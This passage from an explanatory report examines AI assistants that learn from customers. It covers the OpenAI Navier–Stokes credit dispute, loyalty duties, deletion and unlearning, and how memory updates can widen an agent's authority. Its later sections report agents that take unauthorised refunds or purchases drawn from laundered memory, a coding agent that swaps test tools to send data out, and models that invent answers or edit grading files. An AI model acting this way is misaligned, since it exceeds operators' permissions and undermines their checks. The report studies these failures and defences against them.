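The similarity of the proofs can't settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about it. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes this. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with the pair, replied that the company's model had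 solved the Euler problem by entirely different means.

Even a close resemblance between the Navier–Stokes proofs would have an innocent explanation, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the basic method and OpenAI's agents could read published work. OpenAI reports that it gave separate groups all four official versions of the problem. Two of these allow an outside force, so someone working through the list would have tried using a force without any hint from the pair. But different proofs wouldn't rule out influence, since training on expert work could make a model better at a whole field without leading it to copy an argument.

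| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| The pair put their drafts into Codex | Buckmaster says so, and OpenAI acknowledges that they used its products |
| A rumour connected with the pair prompted OpenAI's effort | Established, because OpenAI and Altman both confirm it |
| OpenAI's staff or agents looked up the drafts | OpenAI denies it, and no public evidence shows that they did |
| Training on the pair's data helped the model | Unproven. OpenAI first called it unlikely and then ruled it out for Buckmaster's last two months of Codex prompts |
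| OpenAI's proof takes the pair's approach | Disputed |

The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* notes that no independent process had tested these accounts of private conversations. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) found on September 13 that no evidence proved the pair's work had trained the model.

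Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, had spent months with a colleague discussing related problems with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced on August 1 that its Astra model had constructed the first known non-sofic group, which mathematicians had long sought. Thom, too, had asked whether his conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could reach them. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom called that reply unjustifiably broad after reading OpenAI's more careful wording about Navier–Stokes.

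Thom was surprised that Astra had taken the same route as he had, because most researchers favoured a different one. He had switched off training on June 29, but that left open what had happened to his earlier chats. He doesn't claim to have proof. The two complaints show that customers have no way to check whether such suspicions are true. They don't prove either one, since a company with many mathematicians among its users will sometimes independently reach a result that one of them was pursuing.

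TNW suggests that to resolve the Navier–Stokes dispute, outsiders would need to see the agents' logs and know what kind of accounts the pair worked from and whether the terms allowed training on them. Woit's *A Modest Proposal* calls on mathematicians to demand the training data and the prompts, with dates. OpenAI couldn't publish all its training data without exposing other customers, but an independent auditor could search it for distinctive passages from the pair's drafts. This would work even if OpenAI had removed their names. A match would show that the drafts had entered training, but not that they were decisive.

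Even if the auditor found nothing, OpenAI would still have heard that people outside the company were close to a famous result and spent millions of dollars, by its executives' estimate, to get there too. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now lead someone to set agents looking for it. Purpose limitation doesn't cover this conduct, because OpenAI says it learned of the work through gossip and not from its customers' data.

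Willison also asks what providers mean when they say data is "used to improve model performance". If the pair's accounts allowed training, that phrase would have let OpenAI train on their drafts without barring it from using the improved model to compete with them.

### A duty of loyalty

A stronger rule would forbid the provider from using what it learns from customers against them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed something close to this in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who must act in the interests of the people who rely on them. Balkin argued that some online companies are similar, because people depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and can't see what they do with it. These companies would owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's.

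In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against giving companies a duty of loyalty to their users. The directors of a typical American company already owe that duty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns more by exploiting its users, its directors would have to serve two groups with opposed interests. Khan and Pozen thought this conflict would be especially severe at companies like Facebook, whose income depends on collecting data and holding people's attention for advertisers. They also feared that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning harmful business models.

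Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it even when doing so reduced profit, just as they must obey pollution limits even when dumping waste is cheaper. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They propose a rule against processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust the company, and lawmakers could add more specific rules.

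Balkin's reply answers the legal objection but not the practical one. A director may accept that the duty comes first and still interpret it as narrowly as possible when a broad reading would be expensive. Regulators can measure pollution at the pipe, but they would struggle to tell whether a negotiating model had learned something from A.

The conflict should be milder for an assistant that A pays for than for a free service funded by advertising, because A can cancel if the assistant serves it badly. It becomes severe when the provider has another business whose interests oppose A's. A provider that sells assistants to both brokers and shippers has to disappoint one of them whenever they bargain with each other. OpenAI was in a similar position when it sold tools to mathematicians while pursuing its own mathematical results.

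For these cases, a narrow duty would work better than a general promise to act in the customer's best interests. It would bar the provider from using what its systems learned from a customer to compete with that customer, bargain against it or set its prices. By OpenAI's account, it learned of the pair's progress from a rumour, so this rule would have left it free to work on Navier–Stokes. A broader rule could have required OpenAI to stay out of a race with its customers, but a company whose customers work on almost everything could hardly follow it.

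Balkin, Richards and Hartzog were mainly concerned with individuals. Courts are often reluctant to find fiduciary duties between businesses that negotiated a contract, so A should write the narrow duty into its agreement. It could also require the provider to separate the staff and systems that serve brokers from those that serve shippers, as law firms separate teams whose clients have conflicting interests.

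### Prices set from what the system has learned

Pricing is a good test of the duty because the provider gains exactly what the customer loses. Suppose A pays $500 a month for its assistant. The provider can see from its logs that the assistant saves A's staff 40 hours a month. A values their time at $30 an hour, so the assistant is worth $1,200 a month to A. If the provider uses those logs to raise A's price to $1,100, A will probably still pay, because it still gains $100 a month. But it used to gain $700, and the provider knew how much it could charge only because A had used the product.

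A provider could defend individual prices by arguing that they also help customers who would otherwise be charged too much. A small broker for whom the assistant is worth $400 wouldn't buy it at $500 but might at $350. That is a good argument for charging small firms less. But the provider can do that with published rates based on the number of users or quotes, without examining a customer's conversations to find out how dependent it has become.

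Existing rules mostly deal with consumers. In January 2025 the FTC published early findings from a study of "surveillance pricing", describing tools that can set individual prices using details such as a person's location and browsing. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't forbid the practice. Disclosure lets a shopper look elsewhere, but it would do little for a broker whose staff, memory store and adapter all depend on one provider.

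An auditor could test a ban on using what customers tell the assistant to set their prices. She would open pairs of accounts with the same plan and level of use, have someone tell the assistant in one account of each pair that switching to a competitor would be ruinous, and compare the renewal offers. If the provider raised the price for 5% of the customers who said this, she would have a 36% chance of missing it with 20 pairs, and would need 59 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference.

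An assistant's loyalty to A doesn't protect A's own buyers. Suppose a shipper mentions that its warehouse is full and the load has to leave today, and A's assistant quotes $2,900 instead of $2,650. A loyal assistant serves A by noticing the shipper's urgency, much as an experienced human broker would. The shipper can still protect itself by asking B for a quote, as long as B's assistant doesn't know about the full warehouse.

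Pooled learning could remove that protection. If every broker's assistant learned from the same confidential negotiations, each broker could recognise a desperate shipper and would have little reason to undercut the others. The US Justice Department made a similar complaint about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old.

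A similar rule for freight would make A's $2,200 figure nearly worthless by the time a shared model could learn it. A's list of slow warehouses would lose less of its value, because a warehouse that kept trucks waiting last year probably still does.

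## Whether what was learned can be corrected and deleted

Broker A may not want to wait a year for its lowest price to go out of date. If it asks the provider to forget the $2,200, the provider has several separate jobs. It can delete the employee's comment from the log. It can also delete what the system inferred from the comment, such as a note that A will settle for about 8% below its first quote. If it trained a model on the comment, it can try to remove the comment's effect on the weights. And if the assistant learned something false, such as that $900 is A's usual refund limit, the provider has to replace it with the correct information.

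### What a deleted message leaves behind

Software can find and erase the text entries in a memory store, but erasing an entry may leave the same information in later text. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later wants it to forget this. Deleting the message and the chatbot's acknowledgement isn't enough. Two later replies still reveal the city indirectly, because the model had read the first message when it wrote them.

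Commercial chatbots failed in similar ways. Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it used the fact in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot responded that it would not retain a fact deleted from its saved memories, then mentioned the fact again because the chat history still contained it. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but replies based on the deleted prompts remained. The companies acknowledged the reports, but these individual demonstrations don't show how often deletion fails.

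Ohrimenko's remedy is a program called DeLLM, which records the model's input for each reply. When a user deletes a message, the program also deletes every reply whose input included that message, then every reply whose input included any of those deleted replies, and so on. This could delete a whole history, so DeLLM gives the model only the five most relevant earlier messages for each reply.

In one test, 100 invented people each shared ten facts and asked the assistant to forget one. An ordinary assistant based on GPT-5 nano, told only to remove things on request, still answered 98.5% of questions about those facts. With DeLLM, the figure was 2.5%, close to the 1.7% that an assistant with no memory got by guessing, and the assistant still answered every question about the other facts. In a second test, the ordinary assistant's recall of the facts it was supposed to forget rose from 89%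 to 95%, perhaps because the deletion requests repeated them.

Deleting everything similar to the unwanted message is a poor substitute for DeLLM. To remove as much, a similarity search had to delete so many other messages that the assistant could answer only 25.8% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

However, DeLLM cannot trace connections between things the user said separately. Someone who deletes "I live in Paris" may also have mentioned running beside the Seine. The program could show related messages and let the user choose which to delete too, but no software can guarantee that the remaining messages don't imply the deleted fact.

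In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used memory systems on 135 requests to forget, including requests to forget an inference, a whole category or a period of time. They checked whether the system had stored the information, whether simple tricks could still extract it after the request, and whether unrelated memories survived. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests, and most passed none. Some left the information recoverable, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

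### Summaries, indexes and backups

"Forget" often means something weaker than "delete". *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between making a memory less likely to come up, which leaves some form of it stored, and changing what is stored or recoverable. A customer who asks for deletion usually wants the information gone from storage, including copies that nobody sees.

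In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) looked for those copies in mem0, a popular open-source memory program. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, such as a door code, and then deleted every matching memory. Afterwards, no active memory mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in the program's files. One of those files is a history database where mem0 saves the text of each memory it deletes.

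The researchers then planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had a model write summaries and facts from them, and asked several systems to delete the original messages. After ordinary deletion, an attacker who obtained every file and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each item under its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages only reduced this to 67, because the model had copied those secrets into its summaries and facts. In a smaller run, the attacker could also restore search index entries that had only been marked as deleted and use them to identify 26 of 35 secrets.

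Ameur and colleagues solve this by calculating the key for each summary from the keys of everything the model read before writing it. If the provider destroys the key to A's comment, nobody can calculate the key to a summary based on it, or to a later summary based on that one. The copies become unreadable, even in old backups, so the provider doesn't have to find them. With this method, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

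The drawback is that the method also destroys innocent summaries. A summary survives only if the customer deletes none of the messages behind it. If the customer deletes each message with probability p, and a summary draws on f messages, the chance that it survives is

(1 − p)^f.

When customers delete 1% of messages, a summary of four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one that draws on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and reread its earlier summaries. It destroyed 3.8% when the model took notes on four messages at a time.

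The guarantee does not cover the model's weights, copies made before the request, or the same fact in another message. If two of A's employees mentioned the $2,200, A has to delete both messages.

### Replacing a false lesson

Deleting the false note that A's refund limit is $900 would leave the assistant with no limit at all. A correction therefore has to record the right figure, who supplied it and when it took effect. Ding and colleagues note that many plain-text memories can't mark a value as out of date while keeping it for reference, so an outdated value can only be deleted. Correction and deletion can also conflict. One system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* keeps every old version and leaves it out of normal searches. That would help A explain last year's refunds, but it would be the wrong way to handle a secret, because the secret would still be stored.

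An assistant may have the right information in memory and still not use it. Ding and colleagues describe research in which agents went against users' earlier corrections most of the time, even after retrieving them. The proposed remedy turns each correction into a check that the agent must pass before it finishes a task. For A, software could hold back any quote the model writes without a fuel surcharge.

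Correcting a note also doesn't withdraw the quotes that A has already sent. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offered any way to undo the effects of a bad record. Simply restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can make things worse, because the agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

### Exact unlearning

Removing data from weights is harder, because each training step builds on the ones before it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Unlearning a record a is exact if it produces each possible model exactly as often as training without a would have done:

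P[Unlearn(Train(D with a), a) in S] = P[Train(D) in S]

Here D is the rest of the data, and the equation must hold for every set S of possible models. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because it limits a record's influence without reducing it to zero. Retraining the model without the record meets it, but requires a full training run.

SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2021, reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. The provider divides the data into equal parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers by vote. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it. It can save more time by training on each shard in slices and storing a copy of the model before each slice, so that retraining can start from the slice that contained the deleted record.

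With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data. But if the provider collects K requests for randomly placed records and handles them together, the expected share of shards affected is

1 − (1 − 1/20)^K.

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Twenty deletion requests handled one at a time would each take 5% of a full training run, which adds up to one full run. Sharding therefore saves a lot only when requests are rare. The saving also depends on where the provider puts the data. If it had scattered A's 1,000 quotes at random, deleting them all would almost certainly affect every shard, whereas if it had put them all in one shard, it would retrain only 5%.

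Each model in SISA also learns from less data, which can lower accuracy. On two simple tasks, predicting purchases and reading house numbers, Bourtoule and colleagues handled a few deletion requests 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than by full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public images reduced the accuracy loss to about four points on a smaller task with ten shards.

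The last result suggests that a provider could apply the idea to customers' data by training a base model without any of it and giving each group of customers its own adapter. Bourtoule and colleagues tested classifiers, though, and a language model split into 20 full-sized models would have to run all 20 to produce each word.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that SISA's exact guarantee covers only deletion requests that don't depend on the models' earlier behaviour. In practice, requests may well depend on it. If the assistant revealed some brokers' prices, those brokers would be the first to ask for deletion, and the pattern of requests could preserve information about the deleted data.

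### Approximate unlearning and refusal rules

Most research on unlearning in language models aims for approximate unlearning, which changes the finished model without retraining it from scratch. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted data, so the model gets worse at reproducing it. Another trains the model to answer that it doesn't know when asked about that data.

These methods take little computation, but models often regain the deleted knowledge. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with three common methods quickly recovered it when the researchers trained them on the deleted data again. The paper's own method resisted this better, though not as well as retraining without that data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. After a modest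 amount of further training, accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 points for one method and 30 for another. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had damaged their general abilities.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that further training can undo unlearning because existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which are easy to restore, and barely change the weaker patterns, which are harder to restore.

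Deleted knowledge can return even if nobody is trying to recover it. Providers often round a model's weights to save memory, a process called quantization. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.405, rounding to the nearest tenth erases the change, because both numbers become 0.4. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with the paper's own unlearning method, one measure of knowledge about deleted news articles rose from about 19 to 29 after rounding, although the same measure fell for books.

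Newer methods may do better. With the method in *RepSelect* (2026), the probability of the unlearned answers rose by at most 0.1 points after rounding the model's weights or training it further on other documents. Fine-tuning on material chosen for relearning was a stronger attack. Approximate unlearning therefore does not always fail, but none of these results shows that a model matches one that never had the data.

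A provider can also block the answers without changing the weights. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the unwanted data by topic and has a language model write a readable refusal rule for each group. When a question is close to one of the topics, the system checks the relevant rules and refuses if one applies. With two models, it refused 93% to 97% of questions on hazardous subjects and about 3% of general-knowledge questions. Adding a new rule doesn't affect the old ones, and the provider can discard the data once the rules are written.

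Such rules are useful, especially while a customer waits for real deletion. But the weights still hold whatever they held before, and anyone who removes the rule or runs the model without it can ask the blocked questions again. Pan and Wang count it as an advantage that the provider can reverse a request by deleting its rules, but a customer who wanted permanent deletion would not. A rule such as "refuse questions about A's lowest prices to Atlanta" also keeps a record of what A wanted to hide.

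### How to check that something is gone

A model can relearn deleted material without having kept any of it, because any capable model can learn new facts. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on the data that was supposed to remain. Both receive the same amount of further training on related material that doesn't contain the test answers. If the unlearned model recovers those answers consistently faster, it probably still held traces of the deleted material. But building the comparison model requires the retraining that the provider wanted to avoid. An auditor could reduce that work by planting invented records in a small training run and testing the provider's method there.

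A test of forgetting has to cover the whole system. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, point out that an agent may recover a fact missing from its weights by searching its memory or looking it up with a tool. They therefore propose measuring forgetting by the route that recovers the most information. They also illustrate how a model that has unlearned a fact can be dishonest by inventing an answer instead of declining to give one. If A's old price were removed from the weights, the assistant might confidently quote a wrong one.

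None of these tests can catch every dishonest provider. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can secretly keep the effect of deleted data and still pass a verification test. An auditor also can't tell from the weights alone whether the provider removed that effect, because two training runs on the same data can end with different weights. The auditor needs the provider's records of which data each run used.

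Keeping those records can also conflict with deletion, because a permanent log of everything the system did may contain the information A wanted to delete. The log should hold a random identifier for each record and the dates it was used and deleted, but not its text. A digital fingerprint of the text would be unsafe for something as short as a price, because anyone could fingerprint all the plausible prices and see which one matched.

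### What the law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, in certain circumstances, erased (Article 17), such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or it processed the data unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and it may keep data it needs for legal claims. Like purpose limitation, these rights cover only personal data, so they protect A's employee but not A's price.

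The right to correction has already led to complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the data but not correct it. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his own children. ChatGPT had since begun to search the web and no longer said this about him, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

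These rights apply to a model's weights only if the model contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board declined to treat every trained model as anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it through questions, by any means reasonably likely to be used. A model that outputs phone numbers from its fine-tuning data fails this test. National authorities decide case by case, and the Board accepted that they could order a company to erase a model it had built unlawfully.

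EU law has since moved in the providers' favour. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it but not for one that can't. The Digital Omnibus would write a similar idea into the GDPR. California has gone the other way, and since January 2025 its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

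American regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and required it to delete the photos and the models and algorithms developed from them. The commission obtained similar terms from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. Deleting a model removes the benefit of breaking the rules, and nobody has to prove which weights hold which record. But it also destroys what the model learned from everyone else, so a regulator would find it much harder to require this of a general assistant with a billion users.

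The political climate has also changed. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December the agency withdrew one against Rytr, an AI writing service, though that order had not involved destroying a model. Private settlements can also leave trained models in place. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries and to destroy the downloaded files, but the settlement didn't require it to destroy any models.

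Courts can also forbid deletion. In The New York Times' copyright case, the judge ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to keep even deleted chats, because they might show copying. OpenAI's duty to keep new material ended on September 26, but it still had to hold what it had already saved. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Users who had relied on OpenAI's usual promise to delete chats within 30 days had no say in the dispute.

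### Costs and safety lessons

A provider could object that complete forgetting is too expensive and too destructive. Ameur and colleagues' figure of 73% supports this, since no business would accept losing most of its assistant's memory because staff deleted one message in a hundred. Some of the losses could be dangerous. If A's assistant learned from the stolen load to check truckers' phone numbers, and the shipper later asked A to delete the conversation about the theft, the assistant might stop checking them.

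The same experiments show that much of this damage comes from poor design. Taking notes on four messages at a time reduced the loss to 3.8% and also gave better answers before any deletion. In the session-based system, deleting 1% of messages cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8, but rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored it to 27.9 in 19 minutes. The experiments used models of up to seven billion weights and invented secrets, so the figures would differ for a commercial service. The relationship between the length of the notes and the damage should still hold, because it follows from counting which messages the model read.

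A safety lesson needs a source other than the customer's conversation, so that the provider can keep the lesson when it deletes the conversation. For example, the advice to check a phone number against the official register doesn't depend on the details of one theft, and someone who has never seen the conversation could write it from public guidance on cargo fraud. If the conversation is the only evidence for a precaution, the provider should ask the customer before deletion whether it may keep a general version.

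Providers have to plan for deletion from shared weights before training. A provider that regularly trains new versions from a clean base can leave out deleted records each time at little extra cost. A provider that keeps updating the same weights can't do this, because every new version inherits what the old one learned. Planning ahead also doesn't help with models that providers have already trained on everyone's data mixed together. The objection about cost still holds for those models, which is a good reason not to train the next one the same way.

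### What a provider can honestly promise

| Where the lesson is | A promise the provider can keep | What it should not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | To delete the record and everything the system wrote after reading it, including backups, by a stated date | That nobody could infer the fact from what remains |
| A's adapter | To delete it, or to retrain it without the record | That this reaches other models trained on the adapter's answers |
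| Shared weights, with exact unlearning | To retrain the affected parts without the record and retire the old version by a stated date | That the old version never influenced anything else |
| Shared weights, with approximate unlearning | To reduce the model's ability to produce the information, and to publish the test results | That it has deleted the information |
| Shared weights, with a refusal rule | To block the questions that the rule covers | That the model has forgotten |

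Each of these promises needs an exception for court orders, and the provider should promise to tell the customer when one applies, if the law allows it. The provider should also say how long each step takes. "We delete your data within 30 days" is misleading if it covers the log but not a model that will stay in use for another year.

Before A agrees to pooled training, it should ask whether the provider will retrain from a clean base and when it will retire the old versions. If the provider won't commit to either, A should treat its permission as permanent.

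## Whether learning can widen what a system is allowed to do

Broker A can correct a note that wrongly gives its refund limit as $900, but only after somebody notices the error. Until then the assistant may act on the note and pay out money that nobody at A authorised.

Let P be the set of effects that A, as the assistant's operator, has permitted, such as quoting prices, booking trucks and refunding up to $500. Under the limit on authority, learning may change which of these effects the assistant chooses, but only an explicit decision by A may add to P.

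This rule depends on keeping ability separate from authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides ability into competence, which is what an agent can work out or plan, and affordance, which is what its tools let it attempt. Increasing either does not change the $500 limit.

### How one refund becomes a standing permission

Suppose the assistant saves a note of A's one-off $900 refund without recording that it was an exception. The note could then turn into a general rule in three steps:

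1. The memory software merges this note with others about refunds, and the new version reads "A refunds up to $900 for late deliveries".
2. Another load arrives late. The assistant finds the rule, pays $900 and records in its log that it followed A's policy.
3. At the next update, the software treats that log entry as further evidence of the policy.

The employee made a decision about only one load, but the assistant now has a general permission based on two records, one of which it wrote itself.

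Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* that ordinary memory updates can widen what a system treats as allowed, even without an attacker. They invented office histories in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, in which permissions changed over time. One model turned each history into a memory. A second model saw only that memory and decided whether to carry out new requests, while a hidden record showed which requests the real permissions covered.

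In one history, a manager let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then limited the permission to lunches. An accounting record later listed the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record gave no one authority to buy anything, but the first model added its category to the buyer's permissions, so a $6,000 refreshment order appeared to be allowed.

| How the first model wrote the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
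|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated after each part | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated after each part | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the whole history every three parts | 4.3% | 96.0% |

The errors came from the memory, not the second model. When a structured memory wrongly showed that an action was allowed, the second model took the action in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the memory with a correct one, the model did so in 1 of 390 trials.

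Cerruti and colleagues also added the second model's log entries to the history, as in step 3. The memories gained 171 permission records that cited only those entries, compared with 4 when the added entries had no content. However, unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the share of legitimate requests that the second model carried out fell by 14.3 points.

These histories were synthetic and deliberately included misleading statements, so the rates don't predict how often a freight assistant would make such errors. But they show that a better-behaved model can't fix a false permission in its memory. Regular rebuilding helps, but it requires the provider to keep the whole history, including messages that A may want to delete. An instruction to record only permissions from authorised approvers cut unauthorised actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in procurement but raised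 them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where it made the first model more likely to leave genuine changes unsaved.

A simpler remedy is to keep permissions out of the memory store. If the $500 limit is a setting in A's payment software that the assistant can't change, a false note leads to a refused payment instead of a $900 loss.

A new skill can widen P even when the assistant's memory is correct. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that replaces a local testing program with one that reports to a remote service. The task is still "run the tests", but the agent now sends data over the network. Similarly, A's assistant might learn to confirm delivery times on an outside tracking website, and so begin sending details of shippers' loads to that website.

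A chain of permitted actions can have the same result. If A limits each refund to $500, the assistant could refund a shipper $450 twice for the same late load. Each refund is within the limit, but the total is $900, which A meant to prevent. A would need to limit the total for each load as well as each refund.

### Why the operator has to decide

A set the assistant's permissions according to the mistakes A could tolerate, and agreed to let the assistant learn so that it would use those permissions better. A's consent to learning doesn't extend to new permissions the learning might produce, and the employee consented only to one refund.

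A's tests also covered only the old limit. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. Suppose A tested the assistant on 200 refunds of up to $500. The results may be valid, but they are weak evidence about $900 refunds, which give a dishonest shipper more to gain. They may no longer apply even to $500 refunds if the assistant has learned new habits or, as some researchers fear, new goals.

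Someone also has to answer for the decision to raise the limit. Shajari points out that firms can give employees discretion partly because supervision, professional duties and the prospect of losing a job restrain them. The prospect of losing a job does not restrain an assistant. If a manager raises the limit, A can ask her why and reverse the decision. But if the limit rises through memory updates, the employee can truthfully say that she approved one refund, and the provider can truthfully say that its software only summarised the records.

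Small steps are easy to miss. Suppose that each month's update raises what the assistant treats as the refund limit by 5%. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one sees only a slight change, but after a year the limit is

$500 × 1.05¹² ≈ $898.

The reviewer should therefore compare each version with A's last explicit decision.

A related principle in computer security is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. By that standard, the authority to pay $900 should have ended with the one refund that needed it. Saltzer and Schroeder also required the system to check every access to every object, a rule that *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* describes as the core of access control today.

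In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy added a more specific warning with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also had permission to update the company's billing file. As UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains, a customer could name the billing file, and the compiler would overwrite it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write to that file. The compiler had that permission for billing, and the customer didn't have it.

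A's assistant is in a similar position, because it holds permissions from A and receives requests from shippers. If its memory records a $900 approval but not who gave it or for which load, the assistant can use that authority for another shipper's request. Hardy became convinced that systems needed capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object and grant permission to use it. In A's case, the payment software would require a token for this shipper's refund, and the assistant's general right to make payments wouldn't be enough.

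### Governed individuation

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a design in which an agent can keep learning while its authority stays fixed. Before the agent starts, the operator writes a file that sets out its purpose, its prohibitions and the most it may do. Software calculates a digital fingerprint of this file, and anyone can recalculate it at each start-up to check that the file is still the one the operator approved. The agent's weights, memory and skills are not in the file, so they can change without affecting the fingerprint.

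A separate program, the gate, intercepts every action the agent proposes. It ignores the name that the agent gives the action and works out the effect, such as reading a secret or changing a policy. If A's assistant called a $900 refund a "routine adjustment", the gate would still treat it as a $900 payment. In the simplest version, the gate allows a program x only if

E(x) ⊆ P,

where E(x) is the gate's estimate of every effect that x could have.

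Qin and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can fail. Over n checks,

probability that the agent ever acts outside P ≤ δ_gate(n) + δ_code + δ_digest.

Here δ_gate(n) is the chance that the gate underestimates an action's effects at least once in n checks, δ_code is the chance that a software fault lets an action bypass the gate, and δ_digest is the chance that someone replaces the file without changing its fingerprint. The proof is that an action outside P can run only if at least one of these failures happens, and the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of their chances.

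The formula does not depend on what the agent has learned. An agent that has learned something completely wrong can propose more forbidden actions, but the gate will refuse them. This holds only if the learned parts of the system cannot alter the file, the gate or the store of signatures, and if every action passes through the gate.

The limit is useful only if the failures are rare. Suppose the assistant takes 50 actions a day and the gate has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of misjudging each. That makes 18,250 checks a year, so δ_gate could be as high as 18%.

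By a second theorem, an agent can acquire any number of new skills without exceeding its authority, provided the gate also checks for effects that appear only when the agent combines skills. A's assistant may read A's lowest price and may write to shippers, but doing both could reveal the price to a shipper. The gate therefore needs a separate category for passing secrets to outsiders.

Only an update signed by the operator can enlarge P. The update changes the fingerprint, so the enlargement leaves a public trace. The agent can tighten its own limits without a signature. A swap counts as an enlargement, so without a signed update the assistant couldn't trade its right to make refunds for the right to change shippers' bank details.

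Qin and colleagues tested the gate with two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on programming tasks in which a check kept failing. The forbidden shortcuts included editing the file used to grade the work.

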